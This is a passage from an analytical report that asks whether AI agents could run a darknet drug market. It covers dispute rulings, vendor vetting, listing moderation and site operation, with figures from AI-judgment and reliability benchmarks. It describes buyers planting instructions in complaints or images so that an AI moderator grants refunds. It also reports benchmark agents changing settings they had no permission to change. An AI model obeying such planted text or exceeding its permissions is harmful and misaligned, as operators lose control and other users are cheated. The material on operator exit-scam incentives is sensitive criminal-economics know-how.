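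Cheung used similar methods on 897 forum posts from Wall Street Market and Tochka. Public denunciation was again the most common response, though this may be because the forums are public and complaints to staff are not. Some complaints to staff succeeded. One first-time buyer reported that a vendor had withdrawn every listing and demanded early release of the money, and the staff cancelled the order almost immediately. Other buyers couldn't open a dispute because the page for it returned an error.

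Dupont and Lusthaus (2021), in *Countering Distrust in Illicit Online Networks*, analyzed leaked complaints that members of Darkode, a forum for criminal hackers, made about one another. Darkode had only a few hundred members, all of them vetted, yet disputes were common. Members accused vendors far more often than buyers, usually of delivering nothing or something of poor quality, and the sums were surprisingly small. Only 23.1% of the disputes reached a clear outcome. Forums enforce their rulings mainly by banning people, which does not return anyone's money. A market with escrow should bring more disputes to a clear outcome, since it eventually has to pay the money to someone.

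People still do this work on at least some criminal sites. On exploit.in, a Russian-language forum where members trade software for hiding malware from antivirus programs, "guarantors" hold the buyer's money and rule on disputes, according to *Inside Crypter-as-a-Service* (2026). Buyers look for a guarantor when they don't know the vendor. Moderators close the threads of vendors who break the rules and require a security deposit before the vendors can reopen them. An agent acting as guarantor would need to rule well enough that people kept using it.

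### How well does AI judge disputes?

The best evidence comes from lawful commerce, where researchers can compare an AI's rulings with those of people. Three studies did this with different kinds of cases. In each, a program that always gave the same answer would have been right about 60% of the time, so scores near that level show little ability to judge disputes.

| Study | Cases | Same answer every time | AI's agreement with people |
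|---|---|---|---|
| Tsurel and colleagues | EBay disputes between buyers and sellers | 60% | 86% |
| Sun and colleagues | Shopping disputes decided by 17 volunteer jurors | About 63% | 63.5% for the best single model; 72.9% for a simulated jury |
| Du and colleagues | Sellers' appeals against a marketplace's decisions | 64% in live use | 97.1% in live use |

Tsurel and colleagues trained a conventional classifier, a program that learns from past cases, on about 72,000 eBay disputes. They left out settlements and partial refunds, which probably made the task easier. The classifier agreed with eBay's arbitrators in 67% of cases when it used only the parties' messages, and in 80% when it used only information about the two users. People on a darknet market conceal some of the useful information, such as a seller's country and whether the seller has a credit card on file, so a similar program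 would probably do worse there.

Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *CyberJurors*, tested language models on harder disputes. They collected 6,000 from an online marketplace where 17 volunteers vote on each case after seeing the messages, photographs and videos. The best single model, Gemini 3 Pro, matched the majority vote in 63.5% of cases, about as often as a program that always ruled for the seller. GPT-5.2 matched it in only 48%. Models that could process images did slightly worse on average than text-only models. In a dispute over a hat, Gemini detected the yellowing in the photographs but then made up a claim that the hat was "97% new".

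The researchers got better results by having a small, cheap model play a jury of 17. The simulated jurors picked out the relevant evidence, looked up similar past cases, discussed the dispute and voted. This raised agreement to 72.9%. Agreement exceeded 80% where the human vote was lopsided but was much lower where it was close. Each dispute took about 620,000 tokens, the word fragments that models process. With a small model this probably costs less than a dollar, so the price would not stop a market from doing the same.

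Stronger models released since that test would probably score higher. But there is a limit to how well a model can agree with a jury when the jurors themselves split 9 to 8, and a majority of volunteers may also be wrong about what happened.

*Reviewing the Reviewer* (Du, Li and Huang, 2026) reports by far the best results. Du, at Purdue University, and two colleagues at Amazon built a system for appeals by sellers whose cases a first reviewer had rejected. A language model alone agreed with a senior reviewer 70.8% of the time. Allowing the model to answer that it needed more information raised this to 87.5%. The full system, which also broke past cases down into the checks reviewers had made, reached 95.8%. The percentages suggest that this test had only about 24 cases, so each one changed the score by about four percentage points. The four-week live trial is more convincing. The system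 agreed with the senior reviewers in 132 of 136 cases and never approved an appeal they had rejected.

The reason for the improvement matters more for darknet markets than the score. Du and colleagues found that senior reviewers usually overturned a decision because they had checked something new, such as a supplier's registration, rather than because they had reasoned better from the same documents. A model that couldn't make these checks tended to invent a plausible reason, such as that a document "appears authentic". The cases that the finished system got wrong also depended on checks it couldn't make, including one that required someone to inspect warehouse stock. An agent on a darknet market could also ask for more information, but there would often be nobody honest to supply it.

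An agent would therefore probably settle disputes well when people find them easy and poorly when people find them hard. That may be good enough for an operator, because a moderator's mistake over a $164 order loses one user the money but doesn't close the market. Cheung found that users of both markets considered some losses an acceptable risk of doing business there. EBay's arbitrators are fallible too, and on appeal a second arbitrator often reversed the first decision, sometimes after receiving new information.

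Agents might be more consistent than a changing group of moderators. Du and colleagues set their model to always choose the most likely next word, so it gives nearly the same answer each time it reads the same file. The choice of model would still matter a great deal, since the models that Sun and colleagues tested scored from 41% to 63.5% on the same disputes. Consistency also makes an agent easier for criminals to exploit, because a buyer who finds a story that persuades it can reuse that story from a new account and tell other people about it.

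### Forged evidence and planted instructions

Fraudsters already forge evidence for human moderators, as the fake courier websites show. Generative AI makes this easier, because anyone can now produce a convincing picture of a damaged parcel or a postal receipt. Such pictures may fool human moderators as well as AI ones, so either kind would have to trust documents less and rely mainly on the parties' histories.

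Planted instructions are a problem specific to language models. A model receives both its orders and the evidence as text, and does not always distinguish between them. A buyer could tell the model, in a sentence hidden in a complaint or in the small print of a photograph, that the operator has already approved a refund. A human moderator would recognize the trick, but a model might act on it. None of the three studies of AI judgment tested for such attacks, so their scores may overstate how well an agent would perform against people trying to cheat it. In trials where agents ran shops, customers persuaded them to give away stock without using any technical tricks.

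How much an attacker could steal depends on what the agent controls. If the agent only chooses between refunding an order and paying the vendor, and ordinary code moves the money, an attacker who tricks it can steal at most the price of that order. An agent that can send any amount from the market's wallet to any address could be tricked into emptying the wallet with one message. An operator who wanted the agent to run the whole business would have to give it something closer to this full access, because it would need to pay for servers and transfer the commission.

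### When stealing pays better than commission

Theft by the operator is a larger danger than bad rulings. In *Collective Dynamics of Dark Web Marketplaces*, ElBahrawy, Alessandretti and colleagues (2019) tracked what happened to 31 markets between 2011 and 2019. Of the 24 that closed, 12 ended in exit scams, in which the operators stole users' money. Police raided nine, and administrators closed three voluntarily. The other seven were still active. Some of the recorded causes may be wrong because the researchers relied partly on forum discussions, but theft was clearly a common way for a market to end.

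The incentives help explain this. Staying honest earns the operator a commission every day until the market closes:

*Value of honesty = daily sales × commission rate × expected remaining days*

An operator who steals gets whatever money the market is holding at the time. Incognito, for example, sold an average of about $84,000 of drugs a day and kept 5%, or about $4,200 daily. Lin took at least $1 million when he closed it.

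| Expected remaining days | Commission from staying honest | Better choice if theft yields $1 million |
|---|---|---|
| 90 | $0.38 million | Theft |
| 180 | $0.76 million | Theft |
| 237 | $1.0 million | About equal |
| 365 | $1.5 million | Honesty |
| 730 | $3.1 million | Honesty |

On these numbers, an operator would make more by stealing if he expected the market to last another six months, but more by continuing to run it if he expected another year. This calculation is an illustration, not a reconstruction of Lin's thinking. Because the market grew, the average also understates its income near the end. If Incognito was handling 2,000 orders a day by then, its daily commission was about $16,400, and $1 million equaled only two months' commission. In that case, Lin must have expected the market to end very soon, wanted to stop for some other reason, or taken much more than the known minimum.

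The incentive to steal depends more on how many days of sales the operator is holding than on the size of the market, because a market with twice the sales earns twice the commission but also holds about twice as much in escrow. At a 5% commission, each day of sales held in escrow equals 20 days of commission. Incognito's $1 million was about 12 days of sales, so stealing it would match roughly 240 days of commission. Holding payments longer before release makes theft more attractive, while a higher commission makes it less so.

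Police pressure can also make theft more attractive. If a market has the same chance of closing every day, its expected remaining life in days is one divided by that chance. An operator in Incognito's position would prefer theft once the risk of closure rose above about 0.4% a day, or 12% a month. A successful police campaign could therefore lead operators who have not been caught to rob their users sooner. That may damage trust in other markets, but it also lets those operators leave with the money.

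The calculation leaves out several things. Running costs reduce the value of staying honest, as does any preference the operator has for money now over money later. Theft angers people who may know something useful to the police, and it doesn't erase the operator's earlier crimes. An operator who steals the money can also try to extort more from users, as Lin did by threatening to publish their records.

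The risk of losing its good name would discourage an ordinary business from stealing, but a darknet operator can abandon the name along with the site. Users also seem to switch markets quickly. ElBahrawy and colleagues found that after a market closed, total trading on the remaining markets recovered within nine days on average. An operator who has robbed customers might be able to open another market under a new name and serve some of them again.

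### Could an AI make a promise that users believe?

An AI operator might have less reason than a human to steal buyers' deposits. It doesn't need money for a house or retirement, it doesn't get tired of the work, and it can't go to prison. If it were instructed to protect the market's long-term income, it might keep running an honest site when a frightened human would take the deposits and leave. It might also be more honest than its owner if its training had made it unwilling to steal from customers, though a model trained that way might refuse to run a drug market at all.

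Users would see only the market's web pages through Tor, so they couldn't check which model was running, what instructions it had, or whether there was a model at all. An operator could publish one set of instructions and secretly use another. A human planning an exit scam would have a strong reason to claim that an incorruptible AI was in charge, so the claim would be weak evidence.

Even an accurate description of the agent would leave out its owner. When an agent manages the market, a human still profits and probably still has a copy of the wallet's keys. That person faces the same choice between commission and theft as Lin did, and can take the deposits even if the agent would not. Two years of honest trading would not rule this out, because a patient thief would also behave honestly while the balance grew as more people trusted the site.

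Some computer chips can certify which program they are running. In principle, this could show users that a market's agent was the one its operator had described. It would not show how the model would behave in untested situations, or whether somebody could trick it. The certificate would also depend on the chip's maker, and perhaps on a hosting company, and the police can approach both.

Multi-signature payment offers users more protection because an agent with only one of three keys could not take the escrowed money, whatever its character. It could still stop responding or rule unfairly, so the independence of whoever settles disputes would still matter. *You Can Tell a Cybercriminal by the Company they Keep* (2023) sets out ways to assess criminal forums, such as considering whether their mediators also sell there. Users of an AI-run market could not easily find out whether the agent's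 owner was one of the vendors. Human operators can offer multi-signature payment just as well, so its benefit does not depend on AI.

People have used these markets for years without a believable promise from anyone. Andrei and colleagues observe that buyers cannot hold an anonymous human administrator to account either. Most of AlphaBay's listings used escrow anyway. To attract customers, an AI operator would only have to seem no riskier than the anonymous people who run the other markets, at least for orders small enough that a buyer could afford to lose the money.

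## Could an agent vet sellers, police listings and win users' trust?

Buyers will tolerate an occasional lost order only if most vendors deliver, so a market has to keep most dishonest vendors out and remove those who get in. Fees, digital keys and ratings already do much of this without AI. An agent would take over the remaining work of judging whether a vendor or listing is genuine.

### Who gets to sell

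Markets commonly charge vendors to join. Agora charged about $500, according to *Reputation Dynamics in a Market for Illicit Drugs*, and Incognito charged $750. A non-refundable fee discourages people who expect to make few sales. A returnable deposit, or "vendor bond", also gives the market money to keep if the vendor cheats (Ceci, Spagnoletti and Prencipe, 2025, *Gatekeeping in Online Markets*). Neither would do much to stop a determined thief. Incognito's fee was less than the value of five average orders, so a fraudster could have recovered it by persuading five buyers to pay in advance.

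A market can also check whether an applicant has traded elsewhere. Most vendors use PGP, an encryption program that gives each user a public key and a matching private key. Only someone with the private key can produce a signature that matches the public key. An applicant whose signature matches the public key on a well-known vendor's old profile is either that vendor or someone who has obtained the vendor's private key. Ordinary software can check the signature instantly.

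The signature doesn't show how the vendor treated customers, and when a market disappears, its reviews usually disappear too. After police closed AlphaBay and Hansa, a site called DarkNet Trust appeared, offering to verify vendors, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Police Efforts Help to Erode Trust on Dark Web*. An agent could do similar work by finding saved copies of old reviews and looking for signs of forgery. Neither an agent nor a human would have much to examine if the applicant was new to the trade.

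### Why a drug market bans some goods

Even markets that sell heroin ban some goods. DarkBay banned weapons, and Monopoly banned fake vaccines. One likely reason is that police care more about some goods than others. *How Cybersecurity Behaviors affect the Success of Darknet Drug Vendors* (Balakrishnan and Grinberg, 2025) cites figures showing that US federal fentanyl prosecutions rose by 246% in five fiscal years, while marijuana accounts for only 3% of federal drug cases. An operator who bans fentanyl may hope that police will pursue other markets first. Some markets also ban certain sellers, or restrict goods they consider worthless, to appear legitimate after other markets' exit scams, according to the technology news site SecurityBrief.

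Banning a drug costs a market money. Balakrishnan and Grinberg analyzed about 50,000 listings from 2,653 Agora vendors and found that each additional drug category was associated with 169% higher odds of a vendor being large. Large vendors may simply have more to list, so this doesn't show that variety made them grow. But if many large vendors sell several drugs, a market that bans one drug may also lose those vendors' sales of the others.

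Markets also regulate how vendors behave. In 2018, Dream Market told its vendors not to review themselves, ask for early release of escrow payments or leave accepted orders waiting too long. Code can measure how long orders wait. An agent could look for requests for early payment, but only in messages that users hadn't encrypted. A moderator would still have to judge whether vendors had reviewed themselves.

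### Do stricter markets last longer?

Ceci and colleagues tested whether such rules help markets survive. They identified the main rules from police reports, forum posts and the markets' own guidelines, and discussed them with police experts. They collected data on 56 markets that operated between October 2013 and March 2018, mostly from archived pages of DeepDotWeb, a site that reviewed darknet markets. They excluded another 25 because information was missing.

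They estimate how each rule relates to a market's risk of closing at any given time, holding the other recorded features constant. The table shows the coefficients from their fullest model as changes in that risk.

| Rule | Risk of closing |
|---|---|
| Vendors must prove their identity with a PGP key | 73% lower |
| Vendors pay a larger fee or deposit | No clear difference |
| Buyers need an invitation | 2.7 times as high |
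| Payments need multiple signatures | 4.3 times as high |
| Each step toward banning early release | 1.6 times as high |

The PGP result is fragile evidence for strict vetting, because the difference almost vanished when Ceci and colleagues left the payment rules out of the model. The PGP rule still has the best evidence of any admission rule, but software already makes this check, so an agent would add little even if the difference is real.

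The paper contradicts itself on invitations. In their discussion, the researchers credit invitations with helping markets survive, but their results show a higher risk of closing for invite-only markets in both models that include this rule. This may be because invitations keep out too many customers, or because struggling markets are more likely to adopt them. The security company Cyjax reports that markets in 2026 are responding to fraud with invite-only access and stricter vetting.

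Multi-signature payment had the worst result, although it protects buyers from theft by the operator. Ceci and colleagues suggest that sharing control of payments with outsiders weakens a market. Markets may instead have offered it because users already distrusted them. The study also measures how long markets stayed open, which is weak evidence of whether users got their money back when a market closed.

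A market's risk of closing was about nine times as high if it was online during one of two major police operations, a larger difference than for any market rule. A market's size and its ratings on DeepDotWeb had no clear relationship with survival, so an agent could run a well-liked market and still have little protection from the police.

### Reviews instead of courts

A buyer who receives baking powder instead of cocaine cannot sue, but can leave a bad review. If bad reviews make later buyers pay less or go elsewhere, a vendor who plans to keep trading has a reason to be honest. Two studies have tried to measure how much a good reputation is worth.

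*Reputation Dynamics in a Market for Illicit Drugs* used weekly scrapes of Agora that covered 1,482 vendors and 572,266 reviews. Among vendors with many reviews, highly rated ones charged about 20% more than low-rated ones. Among new vendors, ratings were unrelated to price, presumably because buyers know that a few good reviews can be luck. The 20% difference might reflect something else about the highly rated vendors, such as purer drugs. When the researchers compared each cannabis vendor's prices over time, they found no link between higher ratings and higher prices.

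Eschenbaum and Liebert had stronger evidence because Evolution's sudden closure took away good vendors' ratings through no fault of their own. Before the closure, the most common ratings among vendors who later moved to Agora were at least 99.5 out of 100. In the following month, the most common were between 93 and 93.5, in the bottom 15%. A 1% fall in rating reduced prices by about 1%, and vendors lost an average of $4,800 in revenue before they recovered. The researchers estimate that a vendor known to be good earns $1,650 a week more than the same vendor would if unknown.

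These vendors still had their old PGP keys, which the researchers used to track them. A careful buyer could have used the same keys to confirm who they were, but their prices still fell. Proof of identity evidently didn't replace a rating that buyers could see on the page. An agent that verified and displayed vendors' old records might help a new market attract good vendors, who would otherwise spend about three months rebuilding their reputations.

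The premium of $1,650 a week is about $236 a day, more than the $164 a vendor would gain by not sending an average Incognito order. One bad review would not eliminate the premium, but repeated cheating probably would.

Reputation also determines how much a ban hurts. An expelled vendor with good reviews loses months of higher prices, but one with poor reviews loses little beyond the admission fee and can return under another name with a clean record. Bans are therefore least effective against the worst vendors, and an agent that issued them faster would not change this.

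### What a good rating can hide

Agora's vendors had an average rating of 4.93 out of 5, partly because vendors with low ratings tended to leave. Eschenbaum and Liebert point out that buyers may also avoid complaining for fear of retaliation, since they have to give vendors their addresses.

Buyers also can't report problems they don't notice. In the Agora study, MDMA vendors had the highest average rating of the four drug groups (4.97), even though Eschenbaum and Liebert found that sellers on Agora and Evolution generally exaggerated the dose in their pills. Many buyers seem to have been satisfied with a lower dose than advertised.

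Contamination is more dangerous. Buyers cannot see a small amount of fentanyl in a pill and may even praise the pill for being strong, and buyers who die leave no reviews. Reviews also describe earlier parcels, and the vendor may have changed suppliers since. Heroin had the lowest average rating on Agora, but its 4.80 average would still have looked excellent to most shoppers.

An agent could extract more information from the text of reviews than their average score provides. If three buyers gave five stars but mentioned unusual drowsiness, the average would hide the warning, but a language model could detect it. The model would still depend on buyers to notice the effect, survive it and write about it.

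### Could an agent recognize a disguised listing?

A vendor may avoid naming a banned product and instead use slang, a picture or a hint about its strength. A filter that searches titles for prohibited words will miss these listings, as it would have on Incognito. Language models should do much better because their training text includes drug slang and they can consider the title, description, price and reviews together.

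Vendors also can't make a code too obscure, because buyers have to understand it. If buyers can work out from a listing what is for sale, a capable model often could too. But this applies only when the vendor wants buyers to know what they are getting. A vendor who secretly mixes fentanyl into heroin needs no code, and the listing may look exactly like an honest one.

There is little public evidence on how accurately language models moderate drug listings, but even a small error rate would matter. Suppose a market gains 145 listings a day, as Hansa did, and 2% of them offer banned goods. If an agent flags 90% of the banned listings and mistakenly flags 5% of the permitted ones, it will flag about three banned listings and seven permitted ones each day.

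| Type of listing | New each day | Flagged | Passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banned goods | 2.9 | 2.6 | 0.3 |
| Permitted goods | 142.1 | 7.1 | 135.0 |

Nearly three-quarters of the flags would be wrong, and about 106 banned listings would still get through each year. The agent would still save a human moderator a lot of work. At two minutes per listing, checking the ten or so flagged each day would take about 20 minutes, while checking every listing would take almost five hours. If the agent removed listings without human review, it would take down about seven permitted ones a day, and some of their vendors might leave for a competitor.

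Vendors could also reword a rejected listing and try again. If each version had an independent 10% chance of passing, a vendor would have a better than even chance of getting one through in seven attempts. A vendor who learned from each refusal might need fewer attempts, and could tell others what worked.

Lawful marketplaces struggle with deceptive listings even though they have far more money than illicit ones and can identify many of their sellers. Maiberg (2026) reports in *Scammers Sell Seeds for Exotic AI-Generated Flowers That Don’t Exist* that eBay, Amazon and Etsy have been unable to stop scammers from selling seeds for flowers that exist only in AI-generated pictures. Generative AI helps moderators, but it also lets scammers produce new pictures and descriptions as fast as a site removes the old ones. These companies earn money from sales, so they may fail partly because they don't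 try hard enough.

### Who decides to lose the sale?

Detecting a banned listing only helps if someone is willing to remove it. Incognito's software flagged possible fentanyl, and people still bought fentanyl there. A better detector would not have helped if the operator chose to keep the listings for the commission.

At a 5% commission, a vendor who sells $10,000 of drugs a week earns the market $500, which the operator can see immediately. The benefits of removing the vendor are harder to measure, because the operator can't be sure the vendor would have caused deaths or attracted police attention. An agent instructed to maximize income might therefore keep too many dangerous listings, even if it recognized every one.

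The Agora researchers' simulations of the market's cannabis trade also suggest that an operator who is paid per sale may not want the most informative rating system. In their model, only about 23% of new vendors offered high quality. All vendors left as soon as possible if there were no ratings, but making ratings somewhat less informative could increase the number of sales because bad vendors stayed longer. The simulations rest on many simplifying assumptions, including that ratings don't affect how much each vendor sells.

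A human owner could control which listings the agent removes without reviewing any of them. If told to remove only listings that are certainly fentanyl, the agent would let most ambiguous ones through. Removing anything suspicious would lose more sales. An agent managing the market on its own would have to decide how suspicious a listing must be before removing it, and its decision would depend on how its instructions and training led it to weigh income against harm.

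### Would buyers trust an AI?

Some darknet market buyers already seem wary of AI. Open Measures (2026), in *Increased AI Usage in Dark Web Markets Appears to Be Eroding Buyer Confidence*, examined posts on Dread, a Reddit-like forum where people discuss darknet markets and advertise goods. The company, which sells tools for monitoring online content, used its own software to search posts from the year to December 2026. The 15 most active boards in its data each had about 14,000 to 34,000 posts.

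Over that year, advertisements for brand-name medicines and unregulated peptides increased steadily. Open Measures also reports that sellers have used AI to automate their operations and that the spread of AI around the markets has made some potential buyers second-guess their purchases. These doubts don't establish that sellers lost sales. People who post on a forum may be more suspicious than ordinary buyers, and Dread posts can't show who went on to buy because nobody pays for goods there.

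The finding also concerns sellers more than operators. A buyer who sees an obviously AI-written advertisement may wonder whether the seller has any drugs, since a convincing description now takes almost no effort to produce. The operator's moderator isn't selling anything, so buyers would worry about other things, such as whether it will understand their complaint or believe a vendor's lies.

Users might also see advantages in an AI moderator. It could respond at any hour, apply the same rules to well-known and unknown vendors, and have no personal ties to any of them. It would not be an undercover officer, though police could still take over the site.

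Speed could matter most when a trusted vendor stops shipping but keeps taking orders. The Agora model implies that the largest cannabis vendors made about 556 sales a week. If one of them stopped shipping, about 40 more buyers would place orders if a moderator took 12 hours to respond. An agent that noticed the first cluster of complaints could suspend the account within minutes.

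## Could an agent build, host and secure the site?

An agent could suspend a dishonest vendor within minutes only if the site were online and the agent still controlled it. Running the site requires writing the software, keeping the servers up, withstanding attacks, and protecting people's identities and records. Agents already write software well and repair servers with mixed success. There is much less evidence on whether they can withstand attacks and protect identities, and one mistake in either task can end a market.

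### Writing the software

Most of a market's software does the same work as the software behind an ordinary online shop. It stores accounts and listings, passes messages, and records who has paid for what. A programmer can split this work into features and test each one. Work of this kind suits language models, which have improved fastest at problems whose answers a computer can check.

The best-known measure of this ability comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt a set of mostly software tasks, records how long they take, and gives the same tasks to AI agents. A model's "50% time horizon" is how long the professionals take on tasks that METR expects the model to complete half the time. In March 2025 the longest horizon was about an hour. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues,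 2026) reports that public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks, and that horizons double about every 3.6 months.

Twenty-seven hours is more than three working days for a skilled person. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that this number measures how difficult a task is, not how long an agent can work unsupervised, and that agents usually finish several times faster than people.

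The 50% figure is also an average across tasks with very different success rates. METR tested GPT-5, a 2025 model with a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes, on tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours. It always succeeded at about a third of them, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Retrying could help only with the mixed third, so even unlimited attempts would have solved about two-thirds of the tasks.

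The exact number of hours is uncertain. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% under different assumptions about how long people take to complete the tasks. But a systematic error in those times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3, putting a 27-hour horizon anywhere from 12 to 62 hours. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, compared 26 AIs on 228 tasks. Tasks that take people 30 minutes were barely harder for the AIs than tasks that take two minutes, but difficulty rose steadily beyond 30 minutes. The gains since March 2025 are in that steeper range, so they probably reflect real improvement.

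Agents do worse on real projects than on test tasks. OpenAI reported in November 2026 that its models perform less well on work its employees assign than on METR's original tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calculates that at an 80% success rate, the time horizons estimated from METR's results are 33 times as long as those for real work inside OpenAI and 41 times as long as those for real work inside Google.

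Building a new market is probably closer to METR's tasks than most of that work is, because the agent doesn't have to understand an existing project and can copy how ordinary shops behave. An agent could therefore probably write a working site. It is harder to know whether the site would be secure. A test can show that a buyer's deposit reaches the right account, but passing it doesn't show that a thief can't steal the money.

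### Keeping the servers running

A finished site can still break when its database runs out of connections, unfinished jobs build up, or an update to one program stops another from working. In *Incident-Arena*, Fu, Drabla and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents could handle such problems. They set up three working applications, including an online shop, and broke them in 20 ways. Each agent had an hour to find and repair the fault while simulated customers kept using the system. To pass, it had to restore the service with a lasting repair, without damaging data or making unauthorized changes.

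Across 3,000 trials, the best configuration passed 64.3% of the time. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra passed 59% of its trials, averaged over all its settings, and cost $3.28 per trial. GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Zhipu, passed 31%.

The agents often found the right repair but still failed the trial. They took their first correct action after a median of 3.3 minutes. In 55% of trials they took every action in the reference solution, but they failed 41% of those trials. In about half of these failures, the agent stopped before the system had recovered, for example while a backlog remained. In nearly all the others, it failed a safety check, sometimes because it kept adjusting a setting it had already fixed. Making the models reason for longer more than doubled the cost but raised the pass rate only from 39.2% to 43.8%.

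People still do much better than automated systems on at least some of this work. Fu and colleagues cite a test in which human database administrators safely repaired 93.4% of faults, compared with 17.9% for the best automated system.

A market might survive with less. If it had one serious fault a week for 1,245 days, as long as Incognito lasted, it would have about 178 faults. An agent that repaired 64.3% of them would leave 64 unrepaired. If it could make three independent attempts at each, only about eight would remain. The true number would be higher, because a model that fails once at a task is more likely to fail again. But many of these faults would stop sales for a day without shutting the market down.

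### Why months are harder than one task

Most tests end when the agent finishes the task. A market keeps running, so faults overlap, earlier mistakes accumulate, and nobody resets the system. *SRE-Marathon* (Tian, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tested agents in conditions closer to these. It ran each of three applications for about 90 minutes and introduced about 60 faults in the first hour, with an average of about six active at once. Every two minutes, the agents read the accumulated alerts and decided what to do, without being told when a fault had begun.

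The best system scored 41.3 out of 100, mostly for noticing faults and finding their causes. No system repaired more than 2.4% of the faults while they were active. A fixed-rule program with no language model came second. Some agents left customers worse off than doing nothing would have.

The test was much harsher than a normal hour of operation. It used two inexpensive models, limited spending to less than $8 a run, and removed each fault after four to 12 minutes whether or not the agent had fixed it. Agents do better when they can focus on fewer faults. One agent fully resolved 16.7% of faults in runs with five faults, 6.7% in runs with ten, and none in the full test, though the shorter runs also differed in other ways. *SREGym* (Clark, Su and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 90 separate problems, and Tian and colleagues report that the best result was 78.5% repaired.

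Long tasks are also difficult because small error rates compound. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (Mittal, 2026) found that success falls geometrically as the number of dependent steps grows, and projected a 24% success rate on 100-step tasks. This implies the agent gets each step right about 98.6% of the time. At that rate, it would have less than a one in a million chance of completing 1,000 steps without an error.

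A market's work is more forgiving, because an operator can correct most errors later. Its survival depends on avoiding the few that nobody can undo, such as losing the wallet's keys or revealing who owns the site. If the risk of such an error is the same every day, then:

*Chance of survival = (1 − daily risk)<sup>days</sup>*

| Daily risk of a fatal error | Survives 30 days | Survives a year | Survives 1,245 days |
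|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 74% | 3% | Almost never |
| 0.1% | 97% | 69% | 29% |
| 0.01% | 99.7% | 96% | 88% |

An agent with a daily risk of 0.1% would usually complete a month's trial without trouble, but would have less than a one in three chance of lasting as long as Incognito. The trial would also do little to distinguish a 0.1% risk from a 0.01% risk. The same calculation applies to human operators, and nobody knows their daily risk either.

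### Attacks by rivals and extortionists

Researchers create the faults in these tests to measure the agent, but a darknet market also has enemies who want to destroy or rob it. The operator can't ask the police for help when rivals flood the site with junk traffic, extortionists demand money to stop such a flood, or thieves look for flaws in its payment software.

Filtering out junk traffic is already mostly automatic, as it was on Incognito. An agent could help at any hour when the filter failed. But an attacker can cause several problems at once, and Tian and colleagues' results suggest that agents handle simultaneous problems badly. Attackers can use agents too, and they need to find only one serious flaw.

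An attacker might be able to disrupt an agent without touching it or its software. *SoK* (2026), a survey of the reusable skills that developers give agents, notes that a skill can stop working when the tools or data formats around it change. Attackers can cause such changes deliberately. The survey found that current systems rarely check for this problem in advance.

An operator facing extortion also has to judge whether the threat is real, and whether paying would end the attack or invite another. Repair tests don't measure this kind of judgment, and models are generally weaker at it than at coding. According to Newsroom America, when METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff considered none of the evaluations useful, although they rated the newest models' work as borderline acceptable.

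An intrusion can also look like an ordinary fault, as the brief outage during the FBI's search of Incognito may have. Many agents in Fu and colleagues' trials stopped work once the alarms stopped, so a similar agent might have restored Incognito without checking why it had failed. Incognito's human staff may have done the same, since the market stayed open.

### How police identified the operators

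Human operators have often failed to hide their identities. The table groups the weaknesses in five well-known cases by type. Some revealed who the operator was, while others helped police arrest or convict someone they already suspected.

| Weakness | Cases | Would an agent share it? |
|---|---|---|
| Reused identities | Silk Road, AlphaBay, Incognito | Less, but its owner would |
| Payment trails | Dream Market, Archetyp | Yes, in part |
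| Server errors | Silk Road | Yes |
| Travel and home life | Dream Market, Archetyp, Incognito | No, but its owner would |
| Betrayal by associates | Silk Road, Incognito | Less, if agents replaced the staff |

Ross Ulbricht, who ran Silk Road, promoted it in its first weeks under a username that investigators later connected to an email address containing his name, according to the FBI's 2013 criminal complaint. US prosecutors alleged in a 2017 court filing that Alexandre Cazes, who ran AlphaBay, let a personal email address appear in the site's early welcome messages. Lin made a similar mistake when he bought a domain. An agent has no old personal accounts to mix up with its work, but a person would probably still have to set up the market, which is the stage when Ulbricht and Cazes made their mistakes.

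Payment trails can last longer than the market. Dream Market opened in 2013 and closed in 2019. By then police had identified several of its staff, but not the main administrator, "Speedstepper". Courts convicted two of the staff as high-ranking administrators. Wallets holding millions of dollars in commission stayed largely untouched until late 2022, when somebody with the original keys moved the money. According to DEA's *German Citizen Charged with Laundering Funds Linked to Prominent Darknet Marketplace* (2026), prosecutors allege that Owe Martin Andresen used some of the money to buy gold bars and had them shipped to his home in Germany. Police arrested him in May 2026 and found about $1.7 million in gold. He faces money laundering charges in Germany and the United States, and no court has convicted him.

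An agent could have left that money unspent, because it has no use for gold. But the owner of an agent-run market would eventually want to spend the profits, and would then face the same problem as any human operator. The agent would also leave payment trails when it paid for servers. BornCity's *Archetype Market seized by Europol & Eurojust* reports that investigators used financial tracing along with digital evidence to identify the people in charge of Archetyp. Riehle's *Darknet Trading Platform ‘Archetyp Market’ Shut Down* (2025) reports that the authorities seized assets worth €7.8 million from the market, which had operated for more than five years.

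Even without a private life, an agent could easily expose a site through a server error. The FBI said it found Silk Road's server because the site's login page revealed the server's real internet address, although Ulbricht's defense disputed this. In 448 (15%) of the 3,000 trials that Fu and colleagues ran, the agent failed after changing a setting it had no permission to change. In most of these trials, the setting was in a different part of the system from the fault. On a hidden site, an unnecessary change could expose the server while appearing to fix something else.

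Travel and home life matter mainly because they let police reach a suspect. US officers arrested the Dream Market administrator known as "Oxymonster" when he flew to Atlanta in 2017. Police arrested Archetyp's suspected operator at his home in Barcelona, according to The Record's *Police dismantle Archetyp dark web drug market, arrest administrator*. An agent doesn't travel, but its servers have to be somewhere. Archetyp's were in the Netherlands, where the authorities took them offline, HSToday reports.

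Staff can betray a marketplace's operator only if they know something useful to investigators. An undercover federal agent who had taken over a Silk Road staff account was chatting with Ulbricht just before his arrest. Replacing staff with AI agents would reduce this risk, but Dream Market's history suggests the benefit would be limited, because the convictions of its staff had not exposed the main administrator.

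### Weaknesses that an agent adds

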